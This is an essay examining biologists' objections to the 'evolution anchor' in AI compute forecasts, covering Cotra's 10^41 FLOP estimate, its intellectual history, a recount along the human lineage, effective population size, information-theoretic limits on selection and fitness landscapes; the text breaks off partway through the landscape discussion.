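# Biologists' objections to treating evolutionary history as a compute budget for AI

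## What is the evolution anchor, and what is it used for?

The evolution anchor is an estimate of how much computation animal nervous systems performed between the first neurons and modern humans. The best-known version, about 10^41 arithmetic operations, comes from a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Forecasters use it to estimate when advanced AI might arrive. They reason that because evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, engineers with as much computation as evolution used ought to be able to produce something comparable, and might need much less. If that is right, the anchor gives an upper limit, where there would otherwise be none, on the computation needed to build such AI. Whether it is right depends partly on evolutionary biology.

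### Units and biological terms

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step by a computer, such as one addition. In this report, FLOP means a total number of operations, and FLOP/s means the number of operations per second. Some of the older literature gives its results as rates. A year has about thirty million seconds, so a rate sustained for a year gives a total about thirty million times larger, and it is important to check which one a source uses. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

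Developers train a modern AI model by having it attempt a task a huge number of times while an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the results. Training compute is the total FLOP used in this process, excluding the compute later used to run the finished model. Cotra wanted to know how much training compute transformative AI would need. Epoch AI, a research group that summarised her forecast, describes transformative AI as AI that would affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

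An organism's genotype is its genetic makeup, and its phenotype is the body and behaviour that develop from that makeup in a particular environment. Fitness is the number of offspring an organism can be expected to contribute to later generations in a given environment. Natural selection occurs when individuals differ in fitness and pass on some of that difference, so that fitter variants become more common. Selection acts on phenotypes, even though parents transmit genotypes. It therefore favours a mutation that improves a mouse's memory only if the better memory leads to more surviving young, after accounting for the extra food the added brain tissue needs. Genetic drift is random change in gene frequencies, and in a small population it can eliminate even a useful mutation if the few carriers happen to drown or starve.

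### From Moravec to Chalmers

The argument behind the evolution anchor is several decades older than the numerical estimate. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) argued that biological evolution and human technology both try many possibilities, keep the best and combine the successes, and that both have finite time and materials. He concluded that if a device exists in nature, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly hard. His analogy was that birds, bats and insects showed heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and once engines were powerful enough for their weight, engineers overtook the birds within a few decades.

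Moravec also did a calculation, but he estimated a different quantity from Cotra's, the computation needed to run a brain. He compared a computer with a working visual system. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, which he treated as an image of a million pixels. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on such an image, and the eye handles about ten images a second, which makes 10,000 whole-image operations per second. The PDP-10, then the standard machine in AI research, took 160 seconds to perform one, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. He thought the industry could close that gap in ten years. Moravec treated evolution as proof that intelligence was possible to build, and did not ask how much computation had gone into finding the design.

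In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, objected that nothing guaranteed the field's current ideas would yield human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power then available. That was a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. Computing power is no use without a method for turning it into intelligence. An evolutionary argument has a possible answer to this objection that a comparison of hardware alone lacks, because evolution is such a method. It has produced intelligence at least once, and a computer could in principle run some version of it.

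The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument the form that later writers took up. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out to show that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human "before long", which he took to mean within centuries. One of his routes went through brain emulation, the close simulation of a brain's internal processes. Another went through evolution, and it is short:

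1. Evolution produced human intelligence, by mechanical and non-miraculous means.
2. If evolution can do that, then we can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. So we can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Almost nobody in this debate disputes the first premise, so the argument depends on the second. That premise doesn't mention computing power, and Chalmers thought that the bottleneck in AI was software and that hardware trends were a poor guide to when AI would arrive.

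### Shulman and Bostrom's two arguments

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, identify two quite different ways that Chalmers's second premise could be true. The evolution anchor is based on only one of them.

Their *argument from problem difficulty* treats evolution's success as evidence about how hard the problem is, whatever method engineers eventually use:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
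2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolutionary processes, then human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably manage it before too long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

"Non-hard" means, roughly, that small improvements lead from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, so evolution produces such brains on most planets with life, without extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise and are willing to grant the fourth. They note that the third depends on already believing that engineers are good at finding clever solutions. Someone who believes this strongly enough doesn't need evolution as evidence, because they would expect engineers to solve even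 problems that natural selection can't.

Their *argument from evolutionary algorithms* is more literal. An evolutionary or genetic algorithm is a program that keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each with a "fitness function", and copies the best scorers with random changes. The argument keeps the first two premises above and then continues:

3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to run genetic algorithms that match, within a human timescale, the cumulative optimization that natural selection performed in our evolutionary past.
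4. So before long we will be able to get results comparable to evolution's, human-level intelligence included.

Here engineers need enough computing power, which someone can try to estimate, but no insight into minds. Both arguments still assume that intelligence was not hard to evolve. Human evolution is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because any species able to raise the question will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however rarely it evolves elsewhere.

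### The neuron count

To test the computing premise, Shulman and Bostrom left out everything without a nervous system, because an engineer with electric power doesn't need to reinvent cell metabolism. This excluded the world's roughly 4–6 × 10^30 bacteria and other single-celled organisms without a nucleus. They counted neurons rather than animals because they reasoned that scoring the candidates is usually the step in a genetic algorithm that takes the most computation, and that scoring a candidate mind plausibly means simulating its brain as it develops, learns and acts.

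The count starts with the roughly 10^19 insects alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, they would have 10^24 in total. This is a generous assumption, because many small insects have only a few thousand. Multiplying by ten to cover small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals gives 10^25 neurons alive at once. Humans add very little to this total, since before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people with under 10^11 neurons each, or less than 10^18 neurons in all.

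Shulman and Bostrom then imagine simulating a billion years of evolution for those 10^25 neurons in one year. The simulation has to run a billion times faster than life, so each neuron requires 10^9 times as many FLOP/s. Using neuron models of differing detail, they report that the simulation would need 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. Multiplying each rate by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the total FLOP. The table shows the calculation using their stated inputs.

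| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Rate needed for a one-year rerun (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level models that treat groups of neurons together | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple model of a single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, realistic about electrical behaviour | 1.2 × 10^6 | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Model that divides each neuron into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

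The top of the printed range is correct, but the bottom, 10^31, looks like an error. The least demanding models give 10^34, and reaching 10^31 would require simulating a neuron using only a thousandth of an operation per second. Another passage in the paper also suggests an error. Shulman and Bostrom say that even a century of further hardware progress would not close the gap between the fastest supercomputer of the day, at 10^16 FLOP/s, and the requirement. At the pace they quote, one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, a century adds about fifteen orders of magnitude and reaches roughly 10^31 FLOP/s. That is well short of 10^34 but barely short of 10^31, if at all.

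So they judged brute force infeasible, because simulating that many neurons was "severely out of reach". The argument from evolutionary algorithms would hold only if engineers could search far more efficiently than nature had. They thought this likely, since much of natural selection's power goes into traits other than intelligence, such as immune systems. But they could not say whether the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, which left the estimate too uncertain to constrain much. Later work kept the method of adding up neural activity over evolutionary time.

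### Cotra's calculation

In the draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra estimates when the computation to train a transformative model might become affordable. The answer depends on how much training compute such a model would need with the methods of 2020, and on how fast prices will fall, budgets will grow and algorithms will improve. To estimate the compute needed, she used several biological quantities as reference points, or anchors. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) cites a survey in which Cotra's report was the second most common source that respondents deferred to on AI timelines, behind "inside view".

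The evolution anchor is the simplest of the set, a product of three numbers.

*Time.* Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dates the first nervous systems to the point where animals split from other complex-celled life, about 600 million years ago. She rounds this to 10^16 seconds. (It is nearer 2 × 10^16, a difference of no importance here.)

Estimates of the number of nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, range from 10^20 to 10^22. Cotra uses 10^21 as the average number of animals alive at any moment.

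She sets each animal's computation at 10^4 FLOP/s. That is roughly one operation per second for each of the about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons, in *C. elegans*, the best-studied nematode.

Multiplying population by computation per animal gives 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP/s for all animals combined. Over 10^16 seconds, that makes 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra used nematodes because she concluded that the average ancestor was small and computed very little. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, close to the nematodes' total. But the human population has been that large only very recently, while tiny animals have probably been about as numerous throughout evolutionary history as they are now.

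She estimates that the living world performs 10^25 FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom's total is nearly the same at its low end, where each of their 10^25 neurons needs one operation per second, although one count is based on worms and the other on insects. This agreement is weaker corroboration than it appears, because a more detailed model of the neuron raises the total by up to ten orders of magnitude, and counting animals doesn't show which model is right.

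Cotra acknowledged that the estimate was rough. She had not investigated the inputs thoroughly and had spent less time on this anchor than on any other. She saw reasons to think 10^41 overstated what engineers would need, because wild populations grow as large as their habitats allow, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would use, and because survival in the wild is a noisy test of ability. She also saw reasons to think she had undercounted, because the sum omits the forerunners of true neurons, and because simulating the earliest animals' DNA might take more computation than simulating their few nerve cells. She assumed these considerations cancelled out and left the middle of her distribution at 10^41, with a spread of at least five orders of magnitude and a longer tail on the low side.

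### The anchor's place in the forecast

The table lists the medians that Epoch AI reports and the weights that Cotra gave in 2020 for the evolution anchor and the others. Three of the anchors assume a neural network about as powerful as the human brain and differ in "horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. Horizon length is measured in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person would in a second.

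| Anchor | What it measures | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10^3 to 10^6 subjective seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
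| Neural network, long horizon | 10^6 to 10^9 subjective seconds | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | The requirement exceeds every anchor | – | 10% |

The evolution anchor is four orders of magnitude above the next-highest anchor and about eighteen above the 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. With a weight of 10%, it barely moves the middle of the forecast, which fell around 2050, but it matters for the later dates. In *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, the pseudonymous blogger Meandering Moose notes that on this anchor alone, the chance of affording transformative AI does not reach 50% until about 2090. The anchor is also the upper limit of what Cotra's model covers. She gave a 10% chance to requirements higher still, and assumed that in those cases transformative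 AI would not arrive this century.

Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective on the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in Astral Codex Ten, gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP. Cotra's report gives 10^41, ten thousand times less. The forecaster Ege Erdil also estimated 10^45, but in a separate calculation based on the Earth's energy budget.

### An estimate or an upper bound

People who cite 10^41 FLOP may be making either of two claims. On the *estimate reading*, AI will need about as much computation as evolution used, because our methods are about as efficient as natural selection. On the *upper-bound reading*, AI will need at most that much, because repeating evolution would be enough and any better method would use less.

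Cotra's report contains both readings. Her formal statement of the hypothesis is the estimate reading. It predicts a compute requirement close to evolution's because our architectures and optimization algorithms should be about as efficient as natural selection. She gave that hypothesis its 10% weight and doubted that it was the best guide. She uses the upper-bound reading when she assigns about 90% probability to the claim that the evolution anchor's amount of compute, or less, would be enough. She could understand someone putting the chance that it would not be enough at 25% instead of 10%, but not at 50% or more. One of her reasons was that AI systems had already matched some abilities that evolution selected for, such as recognising objects, with a minute fraction of evolution's compute.

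Most later discussion treats the anchor as an upper bound. Ahuja and Schmidt call it a "soft upper bound". In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere accepts that rerunning evolution, or using as much computation as it did, would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as humans. He therefore finds this anchor especially forceful, even though it counts for little in Cotra's average. But rerunning evolution, which means repeating a particular process in a particular world, is different from matching its computation. Using the same number of operations guarantees nothing unless they go into a process that works, and McCarthy's complaint against Moravec applies equally to that version. Misha Yagudin, whose comments Sempere prints, remarked that it was unclear whether Cotra meant a simulation of all of evolution.

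A biological objection can seriously weaken the evolution anchor as an estimate without weakening it as an upper bound. If nearly all natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, the estimate should fall, because engineers can avoid that waste. The upper bound would still hold, though it would be looser than it looked. But if evolution relied on something the total leaves out, such as the computation needed to simulate a rich environment or a great deal of luck, 10^41 FLOP might not be enough to repeat what happened, in which case the upper bound would be too low.

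Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, makes the fullest case for using Cotra's work as a source of bounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He starts by conceding to critics that the method assumes one enormous run of trial and error will produce transformative AI, which he thinks is almost certainly false. He also agrees that it treats computing power as the only serious obstacle, and that obtaining suitable data and training environments may be just as hard. Cotra's model cannot pinpoint a year because it omits factors that everyone knows to be important, whereas a climate model is meant to include every major influence on temperature and so can be used to make a best guess.

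He argues that it can help identify which forecasts would be surprising. Cotra's projections implied that by 2060 developers could afford training runs about as large as anyone has a clear reason to think necessary, and he put the chance of transformative AI by then at about one half. By 2100 they could afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed, and he put the chance at two in three. He would have had trouble understanding an estimate below one in three.

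The evolution anchor supports that claim about 2100. The bound is very soft, since it leaves a one-in-three chance of being wrong. That is appropriate, because converting computation into a date also depends on prices and budgets continuing to improve for decades. Karnofsky adds a non-biological argument that eighty years is a long time for researchers to find better methods. A bound of this kind would also still hold if AI arrived early, whereas an estimate would be wrong. This matters because Alexander now judges Cotra's central date to have been about twenty years too late.

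### Who has criticised it

Ahuja and Schmidt collected the main published objections, and the critics they name come from forecasting and AI research. Sempere and Meandering Moose both argue that the estimate leaves out the environment in which the neurons operated. Erdil, besides his energy calculation, considered how much to raise the estimate to account for luck in human evolution. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the anchor deserves a weight of only 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would discard biological anchors because he expects new kinds of algorithm to make such calculations irrelevant.

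In *Biological anchors external review*, Lin comes closest to a biological point, though she argues from machine learning. Evolution searched over brain designs, but nobody knows how to specify a space of designs that contains a general intelligence and that a computer could search efficiently. Without such a space, she suggests, the anchor may not bound anything.

There is no known criticism of Cotra's figure by an evolutionary biologist. Ahuja and Schmidt's list of critiques includes none, but they spent about three hours looking and do not call the list exhaustive. A direct search for a biologist's reply also found nothing. The report appeared as a set of online documents and its critics answered on blogs and forums, so biologists may never have come across it. Their silence is not evidence that they would accept the number. Without direct criticism, most of the biological case against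 the anchor has to come from work that biologists wrote for other purposes.

The closest thing to a direct reply predates Cotra's report by eleven years. Massimo Pigliucci, who worked as an evolutionary biologist before turning to philosophy, heard Chalmers lecture in New York in 2009 and wrote a scathing review of the talk on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009). Chalmers had proposed that simulated evolution in a virtual environment would produce superintelligent AI. Pigliucci called this a "blurred and confused mix" of natural selection, artificial selection, physical evolution and virtual evolution. He did not develop the complaint, and there was no compute figure yet for him to attack. He also argued that computing power was not the problem, since computers already far exceeded the human mind in power and speed without being intelligent. Moravec had assumed the opposite, that machines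 were still much too slow, and Pigliucci gave no measurement to counter this. His distinction between natural and artificial selection is a stronger point, because a breeder chooses which animals reproduce with a result in mind, whereas nobody does this in nature.

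## Does adding up animal brain activity measure what natural selection did?

Population geneticists study how fast selection can change the genes a population carries, and what limits that change. Their equations depend mainly on the effective size of the population and how much its members differ in fitness. Neither quantity appears in Cotra's calculation, which multiplies the number of animals by the activity of their neurons and by time. Her estimate of 10^41 FLOP could still be a fair guide to what evolution did if brain activity tracked selection. The first difficulty with this assumption is that most of the animals in the total have no connection to human ancestry.

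### Nematodes and the human line

Cotra used a nematode to represent the "average ancestor" of humans, with a population of 10^21. Similar wording also appears in a textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, which refers to 10^21 "ancestors at any time".

The nematode lineage separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, and since then a mutation that spread among nematodes has had essentially no way into the human genome. SAPIENS, an anthropology magazine, pictures evolution as a tree with living species as leaves and our extinct ancestors as fallen leaves. Cotra's total covers the whole animal part of that tree, but selection shaped the human genome along a single path from the trunk to one leaf.

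The average animal of the past was certainly tiny, but the average ancestor of humans was not. After an early worm-like stage, our line ran through fish, the first four-legged animals, small mammals and apes, all with much bigger brains than a nematode and much smaller populations. Bigger brains raise the total and smaller populations lower it, so it takes a calculation to see which effect is larger.

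The calculation has to include whole ancestral populations, even the animals that left no descendants. Natural selection depends on some animals reproducing more successfully than others, so a fish whose genes died out was still part of the process.

### A recount along the line of descent

The recount in this table is a rough worked example, not a published estimate.

| Stage of the human line | Duration (seconds) | Animals alive at once (assumed) | FLOP/s per animal | Total (FLOP) |
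|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm-like animals, 600 to 500 million years ago | 3 × 10^15 | 10^12 | 10^4 | 3 × 10^31 |
| Fish and early land vertebrates, 500 to 200 million years ago | 10^16 | 10^9 | 10^11 | 10^36 |
| Small mammals, monkeys and apes, 200 to 7 million years ago | 6 × 10^15 | 10^8 | 10^12 | 6 × 10^35 |
| Hominins, 7 million years ago to the present | 2 × 10^14 | 10^5 | 10^15 | 2 × 10^34 |

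The sum is about 2 × 10^36 FLOP, some 60,000 times less than 10^41.

Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line. The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s per hominin is Cotra's estimate for a modern human brain, which is high for early hominins. For the small mammals, she assumes that a model a tenth the size of a mouse brain needs about 10^11 FLOP/s, so a whole mouse brain would need about 10^12. The fish figure assumes a brain of ten million neurons, each as active as a human neuron.

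The population figures are mostly guesses, though there are some limits for hominins. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before agriculture at under 10^7. At the low end, *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) uses an effective population size of about 10^4 in an example based on the human genome. The hominin row would be 2 × 10^36 with the first value and 2 × 10^33 with the second.

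The earlier stages contribute most of the total and have the least certain populations. To restore the original 10^41, the mouse-like ancestors would have needed a standing population of nearly 2 × 10^13, all in one ancestral species at a time. That is about two thousand for every person alive today, which is hard to believe. The fish would have needed about 10^14, which is also a lot but harder to rule out in an ocean.

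This correction seems not to have been published. It is not among the criticisms that Ahuja and Schmidt collected, and a short search elsewhere found nothing. Sempere, who criticised the anchor on other grounds, accepted the worm count as plausible at first sight but said he had not looked at the literature. Ahuja and Schmidt report a related remark by Ege Erdil, that all the abilities relevant to general intelligence developed within the last ten million years. Erdil was discussing how lucky human evolution had been, and did not use the remark to redo the count. If he is right, and an engineer could somehow start from an ape's brain, only the last row of the table and a little of the one above it would matter.

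If the evolution anchor is read as an estimate, the recount should lower it by four or five orders of magnitude, which would put it below the long-horizon neural network anchor. Cotra considered lowering it by several orders of magnitude because engineers could improve on nature, but decided against it partly because that would put the anchors in this same order. She found the order strange, since anyone who relies on the evolution anchor is supposed to believe that our training methods are *worse* than the other anchors assume.

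### Were the side branches failed trials?

A forecaster can reply that the recount depends on hindsight. An observer 500 million years ago could not have picked out the lineage that would lead to humans. Someone rerunning evolution without that knowledge would have to simulate all the lineages, just as the cost of winning a lottery includes the losing tickets.

This is a good reply for the upper-bound reading, in which the budget is an amount of computation that would be enough even for someone with no idea where to look. It is less convincing for nematodes. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and after hundreds of millions of years its relatives still have very small nervous systems. An engineer trying to evolve minds would stop simulating such a lineage long before then, and could decide to do so without hindsight, just by knowing that the goal was a capable brain. Crows, octopuses and elephants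 look much more like trials. The number of such trials needed for a success depends on how repeatable the evolution of intelligence is, which we can't learn by counting neurons.

The side branches also affected our ancestors directly, as competitors, prey and parasites. Many nematodes, for example, live inside vertebrates. A rerun of evolution might need to reproduce these effects. But if the worms matter as part of the environment, there is no reason to count only organisms with neurons, because grasses, fungi and bacteria shaped our ancestors too. The anchor omits them because they have no nervous systems. An engineer could probably represent what a parasite does to its host without simulating the parasite's synapses.

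I would therefore treat the recount as the better estimate of how much neural activity accompanied the selection that produced humans, and the original count as a very generous allowance for not knowing where to look.

### Head count and effective population size

Even the recount assumes that a population ten times larger contributes ten times as much, which population genetics does not support. Selection favors some variants over others within a breeding population. The world's 10^21 nematodes belong to many thousands of species, and a useful mutation in one species does not benefit the others.

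Even within a species, the number of individuals is a poor guide to how well selection works. Geneticists instead use the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population with as much genetic drift as the real one. Suppose a species numbers a million for nine generations and crashes to a thousand in the tenth. Its average size is about 900,000, but the drift in that one generation reduces its effective size over the whole period to only about 10,000. Unequal breeding also lowers the effective size, for example when a few males father most of the young. Humans number eight billion but have an effective size of about 10,000, which reflects a long past in small populations.

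Effective size determines how small a difference in fitness selection can detect. Take a mutation whose carriers leave, on average, one extra offspring per 100,000, an advantage of s = 0.00001. In the standard model of a population whose members carry one copy of each gene, the mutation's chance of spreading to everyone depends on the product Ns:

- With N = 10^4, Ns is 0.1, and the mutation is only about 10% more likely to take over than one with no effect at all.
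- With N = 10^6, Ns is 10, and it is about twenty times more likely to take over than one with no effect.

Hledík and colleagues calculated how strongly selection determines which of two variants a population ends up with, and found that selection's influence increases most steeply around Ns = 1. Well below that value, the outcome is almost entirely due to chance.

The number of animals matters in one respect, because more animals produce more new mutations. But an engineer's population need not suffer hard winters or epidemics, so it could be much smaller than a real species and have no more drift. This gives some support to Cotra's suspicion that natural populations were larger than an efficient search would need, and is another reason to lower the estimate. Drift also means that human intelligence evolved in a lineage where chance overrode small advantages. Either it could evolve without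 selection acting on such small differences, or our ancestors were lucky.

### What a brain contributes to selection

Selection changes genomes, and an animal's brain helps determine which genomes get copied. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, an essay about a different analogy between evolution and AI, Pope emphasises that nearly all of what animals learn is lost when they die. The animals of one generation go through many billions of learning steps, while their differing success in breeding slightly shifts the balance of traits in the next generation. Some animals, such as young songbirds and chimpanzees, learn from their elders, but that learning does not enter the genome.

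A single worm shows the scale of the loss. At 10^4 FLOP/s, a *C. elegans* that lives for three weeks performs about 2 × 10^10 operations. It may leave anywhere from no offspring to about 300. Much of that number depends on luck, but even if it depended entirely on the worm's genes, it would carry only about eight bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

If every neuron in the animal kingdom had been twice as active, with no effect on which animals bred, the anchor would be twice as large but evolution would have gone the same way. Conversely, plants add nothing to the total because they have no neurons, but natural selection has acted on them for hundreds of millions of years.

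Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons anyway because they were estimating the computation needed to test each candidate mind. Their total is therefore the computation required by one testing method, and they thought another method would probably require less. An adequate test of an organism's competence might take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a lifetime.

### Selection measured in bits

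The bit, a unit from information theory, fits changes in genomes better than FLOP does. DNA has four letters, so specifying one takes two bits. In 1977 Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster asked how mutation, selection and the accumulation of information in the genome are related, and Altenberg (2019), in *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?*, still presents this as the basic question.

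The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane provided the starting point in 1957, although he was counting deaths and not bits. For a new variant to replace an old one, carriers of the old one must die or fail to breed. In the simplest case, with one copy of each gene per organism, the total cost of a replacement, in multiples of the population size, is

cost = ln(1/p),

where p is the new variant's starting frequency. The strength of selection drops out, because stronger selection causes more deaths per generation over fewer generations. A variant that starts at one in a million costs about 14 times the population. For organisms with two copies of each gene, Haldane took 30 as a typical figure. A species that can spare a tenth of each generation could then complete one replacement every 300 generations.

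Motoo Kimura expressed this cost as information in 1961. Selection that raises a variant's frequency from p to 1 supplies log2(1/p) bits, which is Haldane's simple formula in different units. So the information gained in a generation can't exceed that generation's cost of selection. Kimura estimated the rate at about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that higher animals had accumulated around 10^8 bits, or about 12 megabytes, since the Cambrian period began some 500 million years ago.

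The physicist David MacKay later showed that sex can greatly increase the rate at which a population gains information through selection. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness depends on the number of good ones. Without sex, a population gains at most about one bit per generation. With sex, a child can combine good variants from both parents, and the gain can reach roughly the square root of G bits per generation, or 10,000 bits for a genome with 10^8 positions. Such a rate cannot last, since it would perfect the whole genome in about 10,000 generations.

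Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit. They imagine a population evolving many times over, with and without selection, and ask how different the outcomes are. If an outcome has probability φ without selection and ψ with it, the information that selection has accumulated is

D = Σ ψ log2(ψ/φ),

summed over all possible outcomes. When selection dictates exactly n letters of DNA and leaves the rest to chance, D comes to 2n bits, as one would hope. The limit on how much D can grow in one generation is

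ΔD ≤ k × N × C.

Here N is the population size and C measures, in bits, how unequal the members' fitness is. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction, and 2 for sexual reproduction when selection acts on both parents.

Their example uses N = 10^4, k = 2 and a modest C of 0.03. The limit is then 600 bits per generation, or 6 × 10^8 bits in a million generations, a tenth of what the human genome can hold. They think it unlikely that this much information accumulated, because some selection was probably strong, which accumulates information less efficiently, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

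The new limit is higher than Kimura's by a factor of N because selection yields the most information relative to its cost when it acts weakly on many genes at once. In one of the paper's simulations, 40 individuals each had 1,000 genes, and a good variant of any gene raised fitness by 1%. Selection contributed only about 0.09 bits to each gene, but together the genes held 88 bits, which the population maintained at a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation.

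This limit constrains the number of lives, so a FLOP total also depends on how much computation is used to test each one. Hledík and colleagues note that the computation a genetic algorithm needs depends on the population size, N, because each member needs a fitness test. In their human example, each individual contributes at most 0.06 bits, so filling the entire genome would take at least 10^11 lives. Cotra puts the computation in a human brain over 32 years at 10^24 FLOP, which would bring the total to 10^35 FLOP. This is an illustration and not an estimate of what evolution used, since real selection probably runs well below the limit and most of our ancestors had small brains. The figure of 10^24 FLOP per life comes from the decision to test each genome by running a complete human brain.

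### The size of the genome as a cap

Genome size limits how much information selection can accumulate, no matter how fast. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 letters, so it can hold 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. Cotra uses this figure in her separate genome anchor, reasoning that evolution searched among compact genomes that code for large brains, not among all possible large brains.

Selection probably determined much less than 750 megabytes, and only part of what it determined concerns the brain. According to Hledík and colleagues, less than 15% of the human genome is under detectable selection. That would be at most about 110 megabytes, and less in practice because different sequences can often do the same job. They add that the rest of the genome could still hold a considerable amount of information, spread so thinly that selection on any one site is undetectable.

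Dividing 10^41 FLOP by 6 × 10^9 bits gives more than 10^31 operations for every bit the genome can hold. But the genome's size limits only how much information it holds now, and selection may have rewritten the same stretches many times as climates and parasites changed. We therefore can't conclude from this ratio that evolution was extremely wasteful or that engineers will need only a tiny fraction of its computation.

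A short answer can take a great many attempts to find. A ten-digit combination for a safe contains only about 33 bits, but opening the safe can take ten billion attempts if the lock gives no hints. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, it takes at most a hundred. The number of bits is the same in both cases, but the search is much shorter when partial success gives guidance. For genomes, whether it does depends on how fitness changes from one genotype to the next.

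### What the operations can stand for

Biologists have estimated life's information processing from DNA rather than neurons. In *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015) multiplied genome sizes by estimates of how abundant each kind of organism is, and arrived at about 5 × 10^37 letters of DNA, or 10^38 bits. They then treated transcription, in which a cell copies DNA into RNA, as a form of computation. At a few tens of letters per second, all that DNA would perform about 10^39 operations per second, compared with 10^25 for the animals in Cotra's calculation. Over the 10^16 seconds she allows, the total would be 10^55 operations.

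Adding up the activity of the world's DNA measures selection no better than adding up brain activity. Most of that DNA consists of copies, since nearly every cell in a body carries the same genome, and cells transcribe their genes to stay alive whether or not selection is changing anything. But counting DNA activity is no more arbitrary than counting synapses. Depending on which biological process counts as an operation, the estimate ranges from about 10^36 for the nervous systems on the human line to 10^55 for the world's DNA. That range is much wider than the uncertainty in any of Cotra's inputs.

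Ahuja and Schmidt call the conversion of evolution into FLOP "very weird" and say it could make the figure too low or too high. They point out that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which, if the conversion is taken literally, is about as much as Cotra's worms perform in two seconds. No species evolves noticeably in two seconds, but GPT-4 could write working computer programs, so equal amounts of computation evidently do not imply equal amounts of progress.

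FLOP can measure the computation needed for a definite procedure, such as simulating a given number of animals for a given time at one operation per synapse per second. In that sense 10^41 is a meaningful number, and someone with that much compute could run the simulation. But the number gives no information about how much selection would take place in it, or whether small improvements would lead from a worm's nervous system to a human brain.

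## Is natural selection a search across a fitness landscape?

Since the 1930s biologists have disagreed about how far small improvements can take a population. They usually discuss this in terms of a fitness landscape, a map on which each possible genotype is a point, height is fitness, and a mutation is a step to a neighbouring point. Selection tends to move populations uphill. If the ground rises all the way from a worm's nervous system to a human brain, evolution needs only time and a supply of mutations to get there, but valleys in between could make the process take far longer or depend on luck.

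### Wright's valleys and Fisher's ridges

The American geneticist Sewall Wright presented the fitness landscape at a congress in 1932, to explain his theory to biologists who found the mathematics difficult. Dietrich and Skipper (2012), in *A Shifting Terrain*, recount that he put the number of possible gene combinations at around 10^1000. He had already told the English geneticist Ronald Fisher in a letter that the landscape would be "very humpy", because mutations that are harmful individually can work well together. Biologists call this kind of interaction between genes epistasis. It can leave a population stuck on a low hill. Every step away lowers fitness, so selection removes the animals that take it, and the population cannot reach a higher hill nearby.

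Wright proposed that a species could cross a valley if it were divided into small, partly isolated groups. Genetic drift could carry one group down into the valley by chance, selection could then take it up the far side, and migrants could spread the improvement to the other groups. Later population geneticists accepted that drift can carry a group into a valley this way under some conditions, but many doubted that the process had mattered much in nature.

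Fisher doubted that the valleys were common. A genotype is a peak only if every possible single mutation makes it worse, and with thousands of possible mutations, at least one is likely to improve it. He expected the landscape to look more like a single peak with ridges running to it.

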